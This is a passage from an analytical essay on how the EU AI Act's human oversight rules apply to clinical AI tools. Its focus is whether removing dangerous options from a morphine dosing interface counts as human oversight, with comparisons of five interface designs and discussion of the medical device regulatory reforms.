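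A **note-taking assistant** that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes is usually not high-risk, because writing down what people said is not a medical purpose and Annex III does not list it. That changes if the assistant also suggests a diagnosis or warns that two drugs may interact, because it then informs clinical decisions and Rule 11 applies. The provider cannot avoid this by excluding such uses in its terms of service. According to the European Commission, a system is still high-risk if its provider excludes high-risk uses in writing but promotes them in its marketing.

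**Bed planning** software is normally outside the class as well. The European Commission gives the example of a system that estimates healing times so that a hospital can manage its rooms and beds, and places it outside point 5(d). Such software manages resources and does not guide treatment. But a hospital could use the same estimates to decide which emergency patient gets the last intensive care bed. If the provider designed or marketed the software for that purpose, it would be hard to distinguish from triage.

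### The dispute over medical devices

EU lawmakers disagree over whether the AI Act should apply directly to medical devices, so the classification of the radiology reader and the dosing tool may matter less in future. The dispute is over which section of Annex I should cover these devices. The MDR and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics (IVDR), which covers products such as blood tests, are in Section A, so high-risk devices must meet all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The European Commission explains that only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply to products in Section B. Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes further rules under certain product laws. If medical devices moved to Section B, Article 14 would affect the company only through such rules, and the hospital would no longer have duties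 under Article 26.

The European Parliament proposed this move on 26 March 2026. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary from a Portuguese innovation institute, identifies it as Amendment 44. The industry association MedTech Europe supported it. The association's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* describes a company whose AI software helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires the company to show that the software is clinically valid and to monitor it after sale. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI would duplicate this work without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check".

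Critics of the change included Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), it warned that AI devices would still be labelled high-risk but would no longer have to meet meaningful high-risk obligations. Supporters had proposed copying the AI Act's requirements into device law, but the group argued that this would not solve the problem.

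The industry's argument is stronger for duties that device law already imposes in some form, such as risk management and monitoring after sale, than for human oversight. Proof that the pathology software usually detects cancer does not show that a pathologist could notice and reject a wrong result. If lawmakers moved devices to Section B, they would need to make device law require that ability, or patients would lose a safeguard that the existing procedure does not clearly provide.

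The Council wanted both the AI Act and device law to keep applying to medical devices, and MedTech Europe acknowledges that this position prevailed in the compromise of 7 May 2026. Medical devices stayed in Section A. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* points out that machinery, by contrast, received a full exemption from the AI Act's direct application. For devices, lawmakers agreed only that the Commission could limit AI Act requirements that device law already covers, and this power is now in Article 2(13).

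The dispute has since moved to a separate reform of the MDR and IVDR, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025 as COM(2025) 1023. Taylor Wessing explains that the proposal would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. The ordinary device assessment would cover any AI-specific requirements. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) concludes that devices might no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. MedTech Europe calls the reform the "critical vehicle" for addressing the concerns that the May deal left unresolved.

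Al-Faruque (2026), in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, reports that the reform would change how the MDR classifies software. This could also take some tools out of the high-risk class. If a tool dropped to Class I and no longer needed a notified body, it would fall outside Article 6(1), even if the AI Act still applied directly to other devices.

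The reform was not yet law in early December 2026. Parliament's public health committee had approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), a Spanish news report of 25 November, said that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council still had to agree on a final text. If they adopt the Commission's approach and it takes effect before August 2028, Article 14 may never apply directly to the dosing tool. It would still apply from December 2027 to triage software that is not a medical device. This would be odd, because a dosing error can be as dangerous as a triage error.

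### Whom the hospital must assign

As long as the Act applies directly, Article 26(2) requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these terms, but their ordinary meanings suggest different ways oversight can fail.

For the dosing tool, competence means enough medical knowledge to recognise a bad dose, including how kidney failure changes the way the body handles a drug. Training must cover the tool itself, because even an experienced kidney specialist may not know that it sometimes relies on a laboratory result from four days ago. Authority means that the doctor can reject a dose without first asking a manager. Support includes enough time, working equipment and a colleague to call. Without it, a junior doctor alone at night with forty patients may be unable to oversee the tool,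 even with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The hospital cannot make up for every fault in the product. Giving doctors full authority to override the tool achieves little if the screen has no field for entering a different dose. The hospital also has to let doctors use that field, because even a well-designed one doesn't help a doctor whose department head punishes people for using it.

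Article 26(3) leaves the hospital free to organise its staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so it could assign the prescribing doctor, a pharmacist or both. Under Article 26(5), the hospital must also inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use if it has reason to believe that using the tool as instructed may present a risk.

### What a radiologist does as overseer

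*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how a hospital might divide this work. Its framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields, separates the task the AI helps with from the task of overseeing the AI. One of its main examples is a tool that looks for acute bleeding in head scans.

The tool highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews these, interprets the scan and decides quickly what to do. The risks include a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment. Using the tool this way is ordinary clinical work, and oversight begins when someone watches for the tool's errors and acts on them.

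In the example, the radiologist notices that the tool has flagged a nonexistent bleed or missed a real one. They judge whether the error endangers the patient, decide to override the output, and correct the report. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight because it can prevent harm to the patient whose scan is being read. One person can be both user and overseer because the framework describes roles, not individuals.

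Other people oversee the tool over a longer period. A senior radiologist audits past diagnoses, and clinical safety officers check whether the tool's performance is declining. If they find a pattern of errors, a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. Another group checks that the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties.

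A hospital needs both kinds of oversight. The senior radiologist auditing the tool may see that it often misses small bleeds in older patients, a pattern that a colleague reading one scan at a time could easily overlook. But an audit a month later is too late to help the patient, so a hospital that assigned oversight only to the auditor would have nobody able to override a wrong output in time.

Gaube and colleagues build on epistemic access and causal power, two of the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. For the head scan, epistemic access could mean seeing the original images beside the tool's highlights, with enough time to look at both. To act on an error, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and a feasible way to intervene at that moment. These conditions add some detail to Article 26's brief list, which does not include willingness.

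Gaube and colleagues also say that oversight must be deliberate, so a hospital cannot assume that whoever uses the tool is overseeing it. They turned the framework into a template and tried it on medical diagnosis, automated insulin delivery, air traffic control and hiring. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. These trials suggest that the template can help a hospital find gaps in its plans, but they did not measure whether radiologists working under such a plan catch more errors.

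The committee in the radiology example restricts the tool. If the committee stops using the AI for older patients, the radiologist can still read their scans and reach any diagnosis. The dosing company's change, however, takes a choice away from the doctor while the tool stays in use.

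## Ways an interface can remove options

The company could have removed the dangerous dose from the doctor's screen in several ways, each of which leaves the doctor with a different amount of power over the tool. A programmer may have capped every order at a limit chosen by the hospital pharmacy, or the model may now select which doses each doctor sees. Or the dose might still be available, two clicks further away.

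### What counts as removal

Option removal is an interface design that makes an action unavailable. If a particular doctor can still complete the action for a given patient and screen, the interface has not removed the option, however tedious the steps are.

Several common safety features do not remove options. A warning gives the doctor a reason to reconsider but leaves the order button working. A default fills in a dose that the doctor can change. Added friction, such as an extra form, only slows an action. A soft stop interrupts the order but then lets the doctor continue, unlike a hard stop, which removes the option by blocking the order.

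*Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, a guide from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, gives examples of both kinds of stop. An infusion pump that warns a nurse about an unusually high dose uses a soft stop. A hard stop in a patient record system can prevent anyone from changing the route for the cancer drug vincristine from intravenous. Vincristine is usually fatal if injected into the spinal fluid.

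A hard stop at least shows the doctor that a block exists. An interface can also remove an option without notice, for example by leaving a dose off a list, so the doctor has no reason to look for it.

The result of the test can depend on the user and the screen. If a department head can approve a blocked dose, the hospital still has the option, but a junior doctor working alone at night may not. If the ordinary order form stays available alongside the tool, the doctor can still use it to prescribe a dose that the company has removed from the tool.

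Who or what chooses the options to remove also matters. Fixed removal follows a rule set in advance, such as a maximum dose. In model-chosen removal, the AI model's output determines case by case which options the user sees. Some designs combine the two. For example, a rule might hide all doses above 5 mg whenever the model predicts kidney failure. The 5 mg limit is fixed, but the model's prediction determines which patients it applies to, so this is better treated as model-chosen removal.

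### Five designs for one dosing tool

Suppose the tool suggests morphine doses for adults in hospital. An ordinary dose can stop the breathing of a patient with kidney failure, because the breakdown products of morphine build up in the body. But some cancer patients who have taken similar drugs for months need doses that could kill most other people. The table uses invented figures to show five ways to build the interface, along with a limiting case.

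| Design | What the interface does | What it removes, and from whom | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rejects any single dose above 30 mg | Higher doses, from the clinician | A fixed rule |
| B | Shows three doses and accepts no others | All other doses, from the clinician | The model |
| C | Shows the same three doses plus "other dose", which requires a reason | Nothing, though other doses take longer | The model picks the shortlist; the clinician picks the dose |
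| D | Keeps the accept button disabled until the clinician opens the kidney result | Acceptance without opening the result, from the clinician | A fixed rule |
| E | Does not run for patients outside its intended purpose, such as children | Advice on those patients, from the AI | A fixed rule |
| Limiting case | Offers no way to reject an output or stop the system | Control over the system, from the clinician | The provider, in advance |

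**Design A** is easy to understand and check, because a pharmacist can read the rule and a doctor can predict what it will block. It would catch a misplaced decimal point that turned 10 mg into 100 mg. But the same limit applies to everyone, so it would let through a 20 mg dose that was dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. The company could also apply the limit only to the model's suggestions, which would restrict the AI but leave the doctor free to type a higher dose. Sales material might describe both versions as a "dose limit".

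**Design B** can adapt its options to the patient. For someone with failing kidneys, the model might offer 2.5, 5 and 7.5 mg. The doctor can close the tool without ordering anything, but cannot use it to order any other dose.

In Design B, one mistake can corrupt both the advice and the limits on it. Suppose the tool uses a normal kidney result from last week and offers 10, 15 and 20 mg, but the patient's kidney function has since declined. All three doses are now too high, and the interface has removed the safe dose of 2.5 mg. Under Design A, the model could make the same mistake, but the doctor could still enter 2.5 mg because the pharmacy's limit doesn't depend on the model.

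Design B also makes the tool's advice closer to a decision. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* distinguishes systems that predict, systems that recommend a next step and systems that decide without human intervention. When the screen shows one dose instead of three, the doctor can no longer choose between doses and can only accept the model's dose or stop using the tool.

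**Design C** removes no options, although the model still influences which doses the doctor considers first. Small changes to the design could remove some. If the doctor had to pick a reason from a menu that didn't include "patient already takes high doses", a doctor with that reason could not honestly complete the order. The doctor also couldn't complete it if a manager had to approve the reason and no manager was on duty.

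**Design D** leaves every dose available but removes the option of accepting the model's suggestion without opening the kidney result. The doctor can still reject the suggestion or enter another dose without opening the result. ECRI calls this kind of feature a forcing function, which prevents an action until certain conditions are met. A hurried doctor could still open the result and close it within a second without reading it. The company also needs to plan for a broken laboratory link, which would leave the accept button inactive.

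**Design E** mainly restricts the AI. A doctor treating a child loses the tool's advice but can still prescribe any dose on the ordinary order form. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a summary from the British standards body BSI, lists excluding vulnerable patients from the intended use as one option when a device's risks remain too high. Design E enforces such a restriction instead of leaving it to a sentence in the manual. It would have stopped the tool from running for the fourteen-year-old in the crowded emergency department, if the record had the right date of birth. If a model decided which patients were too unusual for the tool, Design E would also involve model-chosen removal.

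**The limiting case** is an interface without the controls a doctor needs to reject an output or stop the system. For example, the tool might send the dose it recommends to the pharmacy after ten seconds and offer no reject button. A company could have a safety reason for such a design, such as nurses repeatedly stopping an infusion by accident. But this design removes the powers listed in points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), whereas Designs A to D restrict particular doses or ways of accepting them, and Design E restricts the tool.

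### The order of safety measures

The company's best argument for removing a dangerous dose comes from safety engineering. Annex I of the MDR (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) sets an "order of priority" for reducing risks. Manufacturers must first eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture. For risks they cannot eliminate, they must then take adequate protection measures where appropriate, including alarms if necessary. Finally, they must give users information and, where appropriate, training.

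ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, uses the same order. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a white paper by the convener of the standard's working group, finds no difference in content between the standard's risk management requirements and those of the MDR. The order is also used outside medicine. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* describes the same three levels in ISO/IEC Guide 51 and recommends always trying an inherently safe design first.

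The measures in Article 9(5) of the AI Act follow the same pattern, but the phrase "order of priority" does not appear in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German technology association VDE, concludes that Article 9 sets no priority among the measures.

That conclusion goes slightly too far. Point (b) of Article 9(5) reserves mitigation and control measures for "risks that cannot be eliminated", which implies that the provider must try to eliminate a risk before relying on them. VDE is right that the Act never puts all three measures in an explicit order. The lack of an explicit order makes little difference to the dosing company, because the MDR's order binds it anyway, but it matters more for emergency triage software that is not a medical device.

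The two laws also differ in how far companies must reduce risks. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce them "as far as possible", as did the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The final Act requires reduction only as far as "technically feasible". Blocking a dose is nearly always technically feasible, so that limit alone would rarely excuse a company from doing it. The MDR's limit is more useful because, under Section 2 of Annex I, manufacturers must reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A company therefore has no duty under the MDR to block a dose if the block would do patients more harm than good.

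A European standard may eventually make the order of risk controls explicit for AI systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), has a clause titled "Hierarchy of risk control". In February, before CEN and CENELEC issued this draft for comment in May, VDE described the hierarchy as safe design, then protective measures, then information and training.

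The draft also connects risk management to oversight. Its only normative reference is the separate draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which means that at least some of that draft's content counts as a requirement of prEN 18228. A company that followed prEN 18228 therefore couldn't treat removing the dose purely as a safety question and leave the doctor's role for later. prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set a limit itself, so the company would have to decide how many patients a dose limit may harm.

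The draft has no legal effect yet and carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. In Germany, the public comment period ran until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the page on the draft from DIN, the national standards body.

### Which measures count as safe design

Removing an option is not always at the top of the hierarchy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives interface examples for each level in its 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people use devices. It lists removing features that users can select by mistake under inherently safe design, and software interlocks, which block an action until some condition is met, under protective measures. An August 2026 revision left the FDA's core expectations unchanged, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

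By these examples, Design D is a protective measure because it works as an interlock. Design A could fit either level. The company could say it has designed out doses above 30 mg, while a critic could say the software only checks each order and rejects some.

Design B is less clearly an inherently safe design. BSI says that such a design ensures that a hazardous situation cannot occur, and one of its examples is electrical equipment whose live parts nobody can touch. A model that sometimes misjudges how well a patient's kidneys work cannot ensure that its shortlist contains only safe doses. It can make an overdose less likely, as a protective measure does. The company would therefore need evidence of how often the shortlist is wrong, and could not rely on the doctor having fewer options.

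Even warnings are hard to classify. The FDA lists warning screens as protective measures, whereas the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, treats a pop-up about two interacting drugs as information, the lowest level of risk control. The Johner Institute's view seems better for a message that the doctor can dismiss, because the message works only if the doctor reads it and acts on it. On that view, a company that relied on such a message would have to explain why it could not use a stronger measure.

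### Why engineers prefer removal to vigilance

A good interlock works as well at the end of a night shift as at the start, while training and manuals depend on people. The FDA ranks them last because users have to remember the information or look it up, the instructions may not be at hand, and people gradually forget their training.

ECRI applies the same reasoning to hospital medication. Its strongest group of measures includes forcing functions, barriers and automation. Soft-stop warnings and checklists are in the middle, partly because too many alerts become a burden. Education and reminders to be careful are at the bottom, yet ECRI observes that hospitals often rely on them alone. AHRQ's *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*, from a US government agency for healthcare quality, also places interlocks among the stronger responses to an accident.

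These rankings count against any company that leaves a known lethal dose on the screen and trusts doctors to avoid it, but they don't support removing the option in every case. The vincristine stop works so well because injecting that drug into the spine is wrong for every patient, so the block never prevents correct treatment. A 60 mg dose of morphine is an error for most patients but the right treatment for a few, so a fixed limit below that dose would block correct orders along with mistaken ones.

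### When removal creates a new hazard

Design A reduces the risk of overdose but creates a risk of undertreatment. A cancer patient who has taken morphine for months may need 60 mg, which the doctor cannot order under this design. The patient may spend hours in severe pain while the doctor looks for someone who can lift the limit. The doctor might instead enter 30 mg twice, or write the order on paper, where the software does not check it.

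According to BSI, ISO 14971 addresses this problem by requiring manufacturers to check that their risk controls do not introduce new risks or affect existing ones. The FDA wants them to test for this. Luxardo, Tase and colleagues (2026) reviewed official guidance and published studies in *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*, and expected manufacturers to find this check challenging. They recommend doing it when the manufacturer introduces the new control. For the dosing tool, that means testing the limit on patients who need unusual doses as well as on typical patients.

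A design that saves lives may still not meet the legal requirements, because both the MDR and Article 9(5) require the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. Suppose that, over 100,000 orders, Design A stops 40 typing errors, four of which would have been fatal, but also blocks ten doses that patients needed, leaving each of those patients in severe pain for several hours. Design A probably does more good than harm overall, but the company cannot simply offset the ten patients against the four. It has to show that the remaining risk of untreated pain is itself acceptable. That will be difficult if a simple exception, such as approval by a pharmacist on call all night, would have spared those patients the pain.

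Article 9(5) also requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect users to have, and the setting in which they will probably work. A 30 mg limit may suit a surgical ward where junior doctors rarely prescribe high doses. On a cancer ward, it could block correct orders every day from specialists who know more about high doses than whoever set the limit.

The company could combine several designs. ECRI recommends layering measures because one is rarely enough. For instance, the company could set the hard limit at 200 mg, high enough that almost any order above it would be a typing error. Below that, it could use Design C's shortlist with its "other dose" field, require doctors to open the kidney result before accepting a suggestion, and switch the tool off for children. This would protect fewer patients from a wrong 60 mg order than a 30 mg limit would,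 but the cancer patient could get the right dose without delay.

Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how its measures interact when it applies Article 14 together with the other requirements of Section 2. It allows "an appropriate balance" in implementing those measures, but the aim is still to fulfil every requirement. The company therefore cannot justify blocking a dose solely by the overdoses this prevents. It must also consider how the block affects the doctor's ability to override the tool.

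## Whether removing options counts as human oversight

Removing an unsafe option can contribute to human oversight, but it does not satisfy Article 14 by itself, and some ways of doing it conflict with the article. Much of this conclusion is inference, because the article does not mention removing options and there appears to be no European Commission guidance or court ruling on the point.

The answer also depends on how much the dosing company claims. It told the hospital manager that hiding the dangerous dose is how the tool meets the rule on human oversight. The company could much more easily defend the more modest claim that hiding the dose is one of several features that help doctors oversee the tool.

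### The argument for "yes"

The company can base most of its argument on Article 14 itself. Paragraph 3(a) allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, and the company has built this one in. The European Commission's summary of the article lists "built-in safeguards" as a possible oversight measure. Paragraph 1 makes interface tools part of the provider's duty, and the company has changed the interface. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, and fewer patients should now receive an overdose.

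Recital 73 contains the wording most useful to the company. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in "operational constraints" which it cannot override, and that it responds to the "human operator". Under the recital, at least some built-in limits therefore count as oversight measures. In 2020, while planning the Act, the Commission also listed limits imposed during design among the forms that human oversight could take.

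The company can also point to paragraph 5, which blocks any action on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it. It could argue that if this block can be an oversight measure, so can a block on ordering a lethal dose.

These passages suggest that a built-in restriction can be an oversight measure, but they do not yet show that hiding a dose is one.

### Why reducing risk is not enough

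Paragraphs 1 and 3(a) specify where the provider can put an oversight measure, but not what counts as one. A longer-lasting battery in an infusion pump is built in and reduces risk, but it doesn't help anyone oversee the pump. The Act doesn't define "oversight measure", so the company could argue that a broad reading fits the text. But paragraph 4 narrows the term, because the five abilities it lists serve to implement the three paragraphs on which the company relies.

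Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, connects the paragraphs in the same way. In its guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025) explains that the measures a provider uses to meet paragraphs 1 to 3 must allow the people overseeing the system to understand it and to be aware of their own autonomy over it. The guide is not binding, but AESIA expects the Spanish guides to serve as a basis for the Commission's own. On this reading, the company must explain what hiding the dose helps the doctor do.

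The company reads paragraph 2 too broadly. If every measure that reduced risk counted as oversight, good training data under Article 10 and accurate predictions under Article 15 would count too, and Article 14 would add nothing to them. Paragraph 2 also gives priority to risks that persist, and a risk that the company has removed by design under Article 9 no longer persists.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), supports this division of labour. It argues that oversight should complement a sound system, not compensate for a defective one, though it does not offer a legal interpretation. This argument is a good reason to remove a known lethal dose instead of relying on a tired doctor to notice it. It is also a reason to treat safe design and human oversight as separate tasks.

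The company's best answer, which is correct, is that "in particular" does not mean "only" and that one feature can serve two articles. For example, a limit that catches tenfold typing errors might let doctors give more attention to the doses that need judgement. But the company would have to show this with evidence about how doctors oversee the tool, not just how many overdoses the limit prevents.

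### Whom the built-in limits restrict

The limits in Recital 73, which "the system itself" cannot override, keep the AI within bounds that people have set. The Commission's 2020 examples were a driverless car that stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable, and one that always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle ahead. Neither limit prevents a person from taking over the driving. A dosing tool would follow the same pattern if its model could never suggest more than 30 mg but the doctor could still order more.

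The company can reasonably reply that the order form belongs to the same product as the model, so a limit on what the form sends to the pharmacy is also a limit on the system. On that view, a 30 mg cap is an operational constraint even when a doctor typed the dose, and the recital's wording does not exclude this reading.

But the same sentence of the recital also calls for a system that responds to the human operator, and a form that rejects a doctor's considered order of 60 mg does not respond to the doctor. The company might answer that Article 3(8) defines an "operator" as a provider, a deployer or another party in the supply chain, so the tool responds to its operator whenever it obeys the company's settings. That answer is unconvincing because the recital refers to a "human" operator.

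Recital 73 also calls for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers, so that they can decide "if, when and how to intervene". A doctor cannot make that decision about a dose if the interface hides it without notice. Even if the company were right about the recital's wording, it would need support in the articles.

The two-person rule also differs from hiding a dose because it only stops the deployer from acting on the AI's output until two people have confirmed it. Hiding a dose stops the doctor from choosing it even after judging it to be right. According to Recital 73, the two people can include the person using the system, the check should not cause unnecessary delay, and automatic log entries can be enough to record it. Lawmakers were trying to add human judgement without adding much delay or record-keeping.

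Paragraph 5 still helps the company in one respect, because it shows that a block can be an oversight measure when human judgement lifts it. This is useful for Design D, which disables the accept button until the doctor has opened the kidney result, but much less useful for a design that removes a dose entirely.

### What the doctor gains and loses

Hiding a dose gives the doctor none of the five abilities in paragraph 4, and it can weaken some of them. Suppose a fault makes the model recommend 40 mg of morphine for a patient with failing kidneys, and a filter deletes the recommendation before it reaches the screen. The patient is safer, but the doctor no longer sees an obvious sign of a malfunction, which they should be able to detect under point (a). The same fault may have produced other recommendations that look plausible enough to pass the filter.

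The doctor may also start to assume that any dose still on the screen is safe, which is the over-reliance that point (b) addresses. If nothing on the screen shows that doses are missing, the doctor may assume the list includes every reasonable choice, which is a misreading of the output under point (c).

The company can fairly reply that no single measure has to provide all five abilities. A stop button is an oversight measure even though it doesn't explain the model's limitations. Hiding the dose could likewise be one of several measures. For example, the screen could state that doses above 5 mg are hidden because of yesterday's kidney result, show that result and let the doctor challenge it. The restriction would then draw the doctor's attention to the kidney result, which is the most important fact in the decision.

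This design is sensible and probably the best version of the company's change. But the explanation and the right to challenge are what help the doctor oversee the tool, and the company could have offered both without hiding anything.

### Limits that people set and revise

The company's argument is stronger if the overseer is a hospital pharmacist who sets the limit, rather than the doctor who must work within it. Baum and Laux (2026) provide terms for this in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*: a person is a gate if the system cannot produce a decision without them, and a switch if the system runs without them but they can change its course. They consider human oversight a switch.

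A person can use that switch while the system is making a decision, later when reviewing its decisions, or in advance to set limits, which Baum and Laux call "anticipatory" involvement. Their example is a vehicle whose emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person may be able to adjust beforehand the distance at which it starts.

Every design choice limits what a system will later do, so Baum and Laux set three conditions to separate anticipatory involvement from ordinary design. The person must act during the system's working life, set the limits for a particular setting, and, most importantly, be able to inspect the results and revise the limits, because a choice that nobody can revisit counts only as design.

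Suppose a hospital pharmacist caps morphine orders at 30 mg, reviews the blocked orders each month, finds eleven that cancer patients needed, and raises the cap to 200 mg on the cancer ward. On Baum and Laux's account, the pharmacist is helping to control the system. If the software company had instead fixed the cap at 30 mg for every hospital and never revisited it, it would only have designed a product. The two caps might look identical to a doctor on the ward. AESIA's description of human command over a system also allows for the pharmacist's role, because it includes deciding how much discretion people have when they use the system. In the same passage, AESIA mentions guaranteeing that people can ignore the system's decisions.

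This argument is limited because Baum and Laux do not set out to interpret the Act's own terms. They also require an overseer to be systematically prepared and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so a pharmacist who picked a number once and never looked at it again would not qualify.

Timing is the more serious problem. A cap set in March cannot correct a wrong dose on a Saturday night in June, and Baum and Laux accept that only real-time involvement can change a particular decision. The article does not say so explicitly, but because point (d) applies "in any particular situation", the pharmacist's work can supplement a power to override at the bedside but cannot replace it.

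### Power over the output and power to prescribe

Point (d) gives the doctor power over the AI's output, but not a right to order every possible treatment through this particular software. That distinction helps the company, because a doctor who orders 10 mg when the tool suggests 20 mg has overridden the output, even though the form would have rejected 60 mg. Similarly, a hospital can bar junior doctors from prescribing certain drugs without limiting their power to reject the tool's advice.

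The distinction is less helpful when the form rejects the dose the patient needs. If the tool suggests 20 mg for a cancer patient who needs 60 mg, the doctor can refuse the suggestion but cannot enter the right dose. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, blocking the only adequate dose takes away the doctor's causal power, whereas blocking a mistaken order of 100 mg leaves it intact because that order would not have averted any risk.

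Point (d) mentions deciding not to use the system "or" to disregard, override or reverse its output, so the company could argue that a provider needs to offer only one of these options. The grammar allows that reading, but the overseer is the person who must be able "to decide", so it seems more natural that the doctor chooses among them, not the provider. A court might be more lenient with a tool that only gives advice. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can overwrite or disregard the output and then report problems to the provider.

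A way to prescribe outside the tool could therefore be enough. A doctor who closes the tool and prescribes on the hospital's ordinary form has decided not to use it, and point (d) does not require the doctor to make that decision inside the tool. However, paragraph 4 puts the duty on the provider, and the company does not control the hospital's other software. The company should therefore identify access to the ordinary form as a measure for the hospital to carry out under paragraph 3(b), and its instructions should tell the hospital to keep the form available.

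The doctor must also know about the route, have permission to use it and be able to finish the order before the delay harms the patient. A paper form in a pharmacy office that is locked at night would not meet these conditions for a patient who needs treatment then. A button beside the shortlist that opened the ordinary form, with the patient's details filled in, would probably meet them.

Whether staff are allowed to use an override is easy to overlook. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. The same could happen with a dosing tool that has a good override, and that would be the hospital's failure under Article 26 more than the company's under Article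 14.

### When the model chooses what to remove

The model in Design B has done more than produce the three doses on the screen, though the company would probably say that those doses are the output and that the doctor remains free to choose among them or reject them all.

Under the Act's definition, AI systems produce outputs by inference. When the model infers from a kidney result that the doctor may order 2.5, 5 or 7.5 mg, it also infers that the doctor may not order 1 mg or 10 mg, because selecting the permitted doses excludes all others. The exclusion is therefore arguably also an output, and under point (d) the doctor must be able to override it. A free choice among the three doses does not let the doctor override the exclusion, because the other doses remain unavailable whichever one the doctor picks.

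Annex III classifies recruitment systems that "filter job applications" as high-risk, so the Act already recognises filtering as something an AI system does. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such software extracts information from CVs, scores and ranks the applicants, and produces a shortlist for recruiters, who make the final decision. If the software wrongly gives a qualified nurse a low score, she may never appear on the shortlist. It would be strange to say the recruiter had full power over the output because they could choose freely among everyone else.

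The EDPS similarly observes that decision-support systems in general can present people with "filtered options", and that the final choice may already be constrained in ways that are hard to see or override. Where people rely heavily on such a system, the EDPS recommends that the deployer treat it as if it were acting autonomously and oversee it accordingly. This is a policy recommendation, but it fits Design B well because the doctor can choose only from options the model has already selected.

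A fixed rule is different because it applies a person's decision. When a form rejects 60 mg because a pharmacist set a maximum of 30 mg, the model has inferred nothing, and Recital 12 excludes rules made solely by people from the definition of AI. On this reasoning, point (d) does not entitle the doctor to override the rule itself, although the rule can still make it harder for the doctor to replace a bad suggestion.

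A hospital could object that point (d) covers the output of the whole "high-risk AI system", which includes ordinary code as well as a learned model. On that reading, every refusal the product displays is an output, even if a person wrote the rule behind it. The objection is reasonable, but the narrower reading seems better because the Act's definition ties outputs to inference. No authority has confirmed the narrower reading, however, so a company that relied on it would be taking a risk.

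The company's original change could be either a fixed removal or a result of the model's output. If the software compares each laboratory result with a threshold that a pharmacist chose, the removal is fixed. If the model predicts which patients have failing kidneys, the block follows from that output, so the doctor should be able to correct the prediction and thereby lift the block. For example, if the model relied on a blood sample from the patient in the next bed, a doctor who can record the mistake but still cannot order the normal dose has not overridden the output.

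The company cannot justify locking the doctor into a shortlist by showing that the list is almost always right, because point (d) concerns the particular situation. Sterz and colleagues describe research on systems that offer a person a set of answers, calibrated so that the set contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. At a setting of 95%, up to about 50 in every 1,000 patients could get a list without the right dose. Such a list might still improve the average result, but the doctor would be unable to choose the right dose for those patients. The systems in this research also act without the person whenever the set contains a single answer. In a hospital, that would leave the doctor with nothing to decide when the model was most confident, even if it was wrong.

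Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight depends on an assessment at least partly independent of the system. In Design B, one error can corrupt both the advice and the alternatives, so the list provides no independent check on the model. This is another reason to be stricter when the model chooses which options to remove.

### Verdicts on the designs

The table applies this reasoning to the designs for the morphine tool. Verdicts marked "text" follow fairly directly from the Act's wording, while those marked "inference" require a further step that a court could disagree with.

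| Design | Verdict | Basis | What "as appropriate and proportionate" could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, capping only the model's suggestions | Supports oversight | Recital 73 and inference | Little, since the doctor loses no option |
| A, capping every order | Neutral if the doctor can order more by another route in time; otherwise conflicts | Inference | Could excuse a very high cap, but hardly a low one |
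| B, the model's three doses only | Conflicts; neutral at best if the ordinary form is within easy reach | Inference | Could add conditions to the override, but probably not abolish it |
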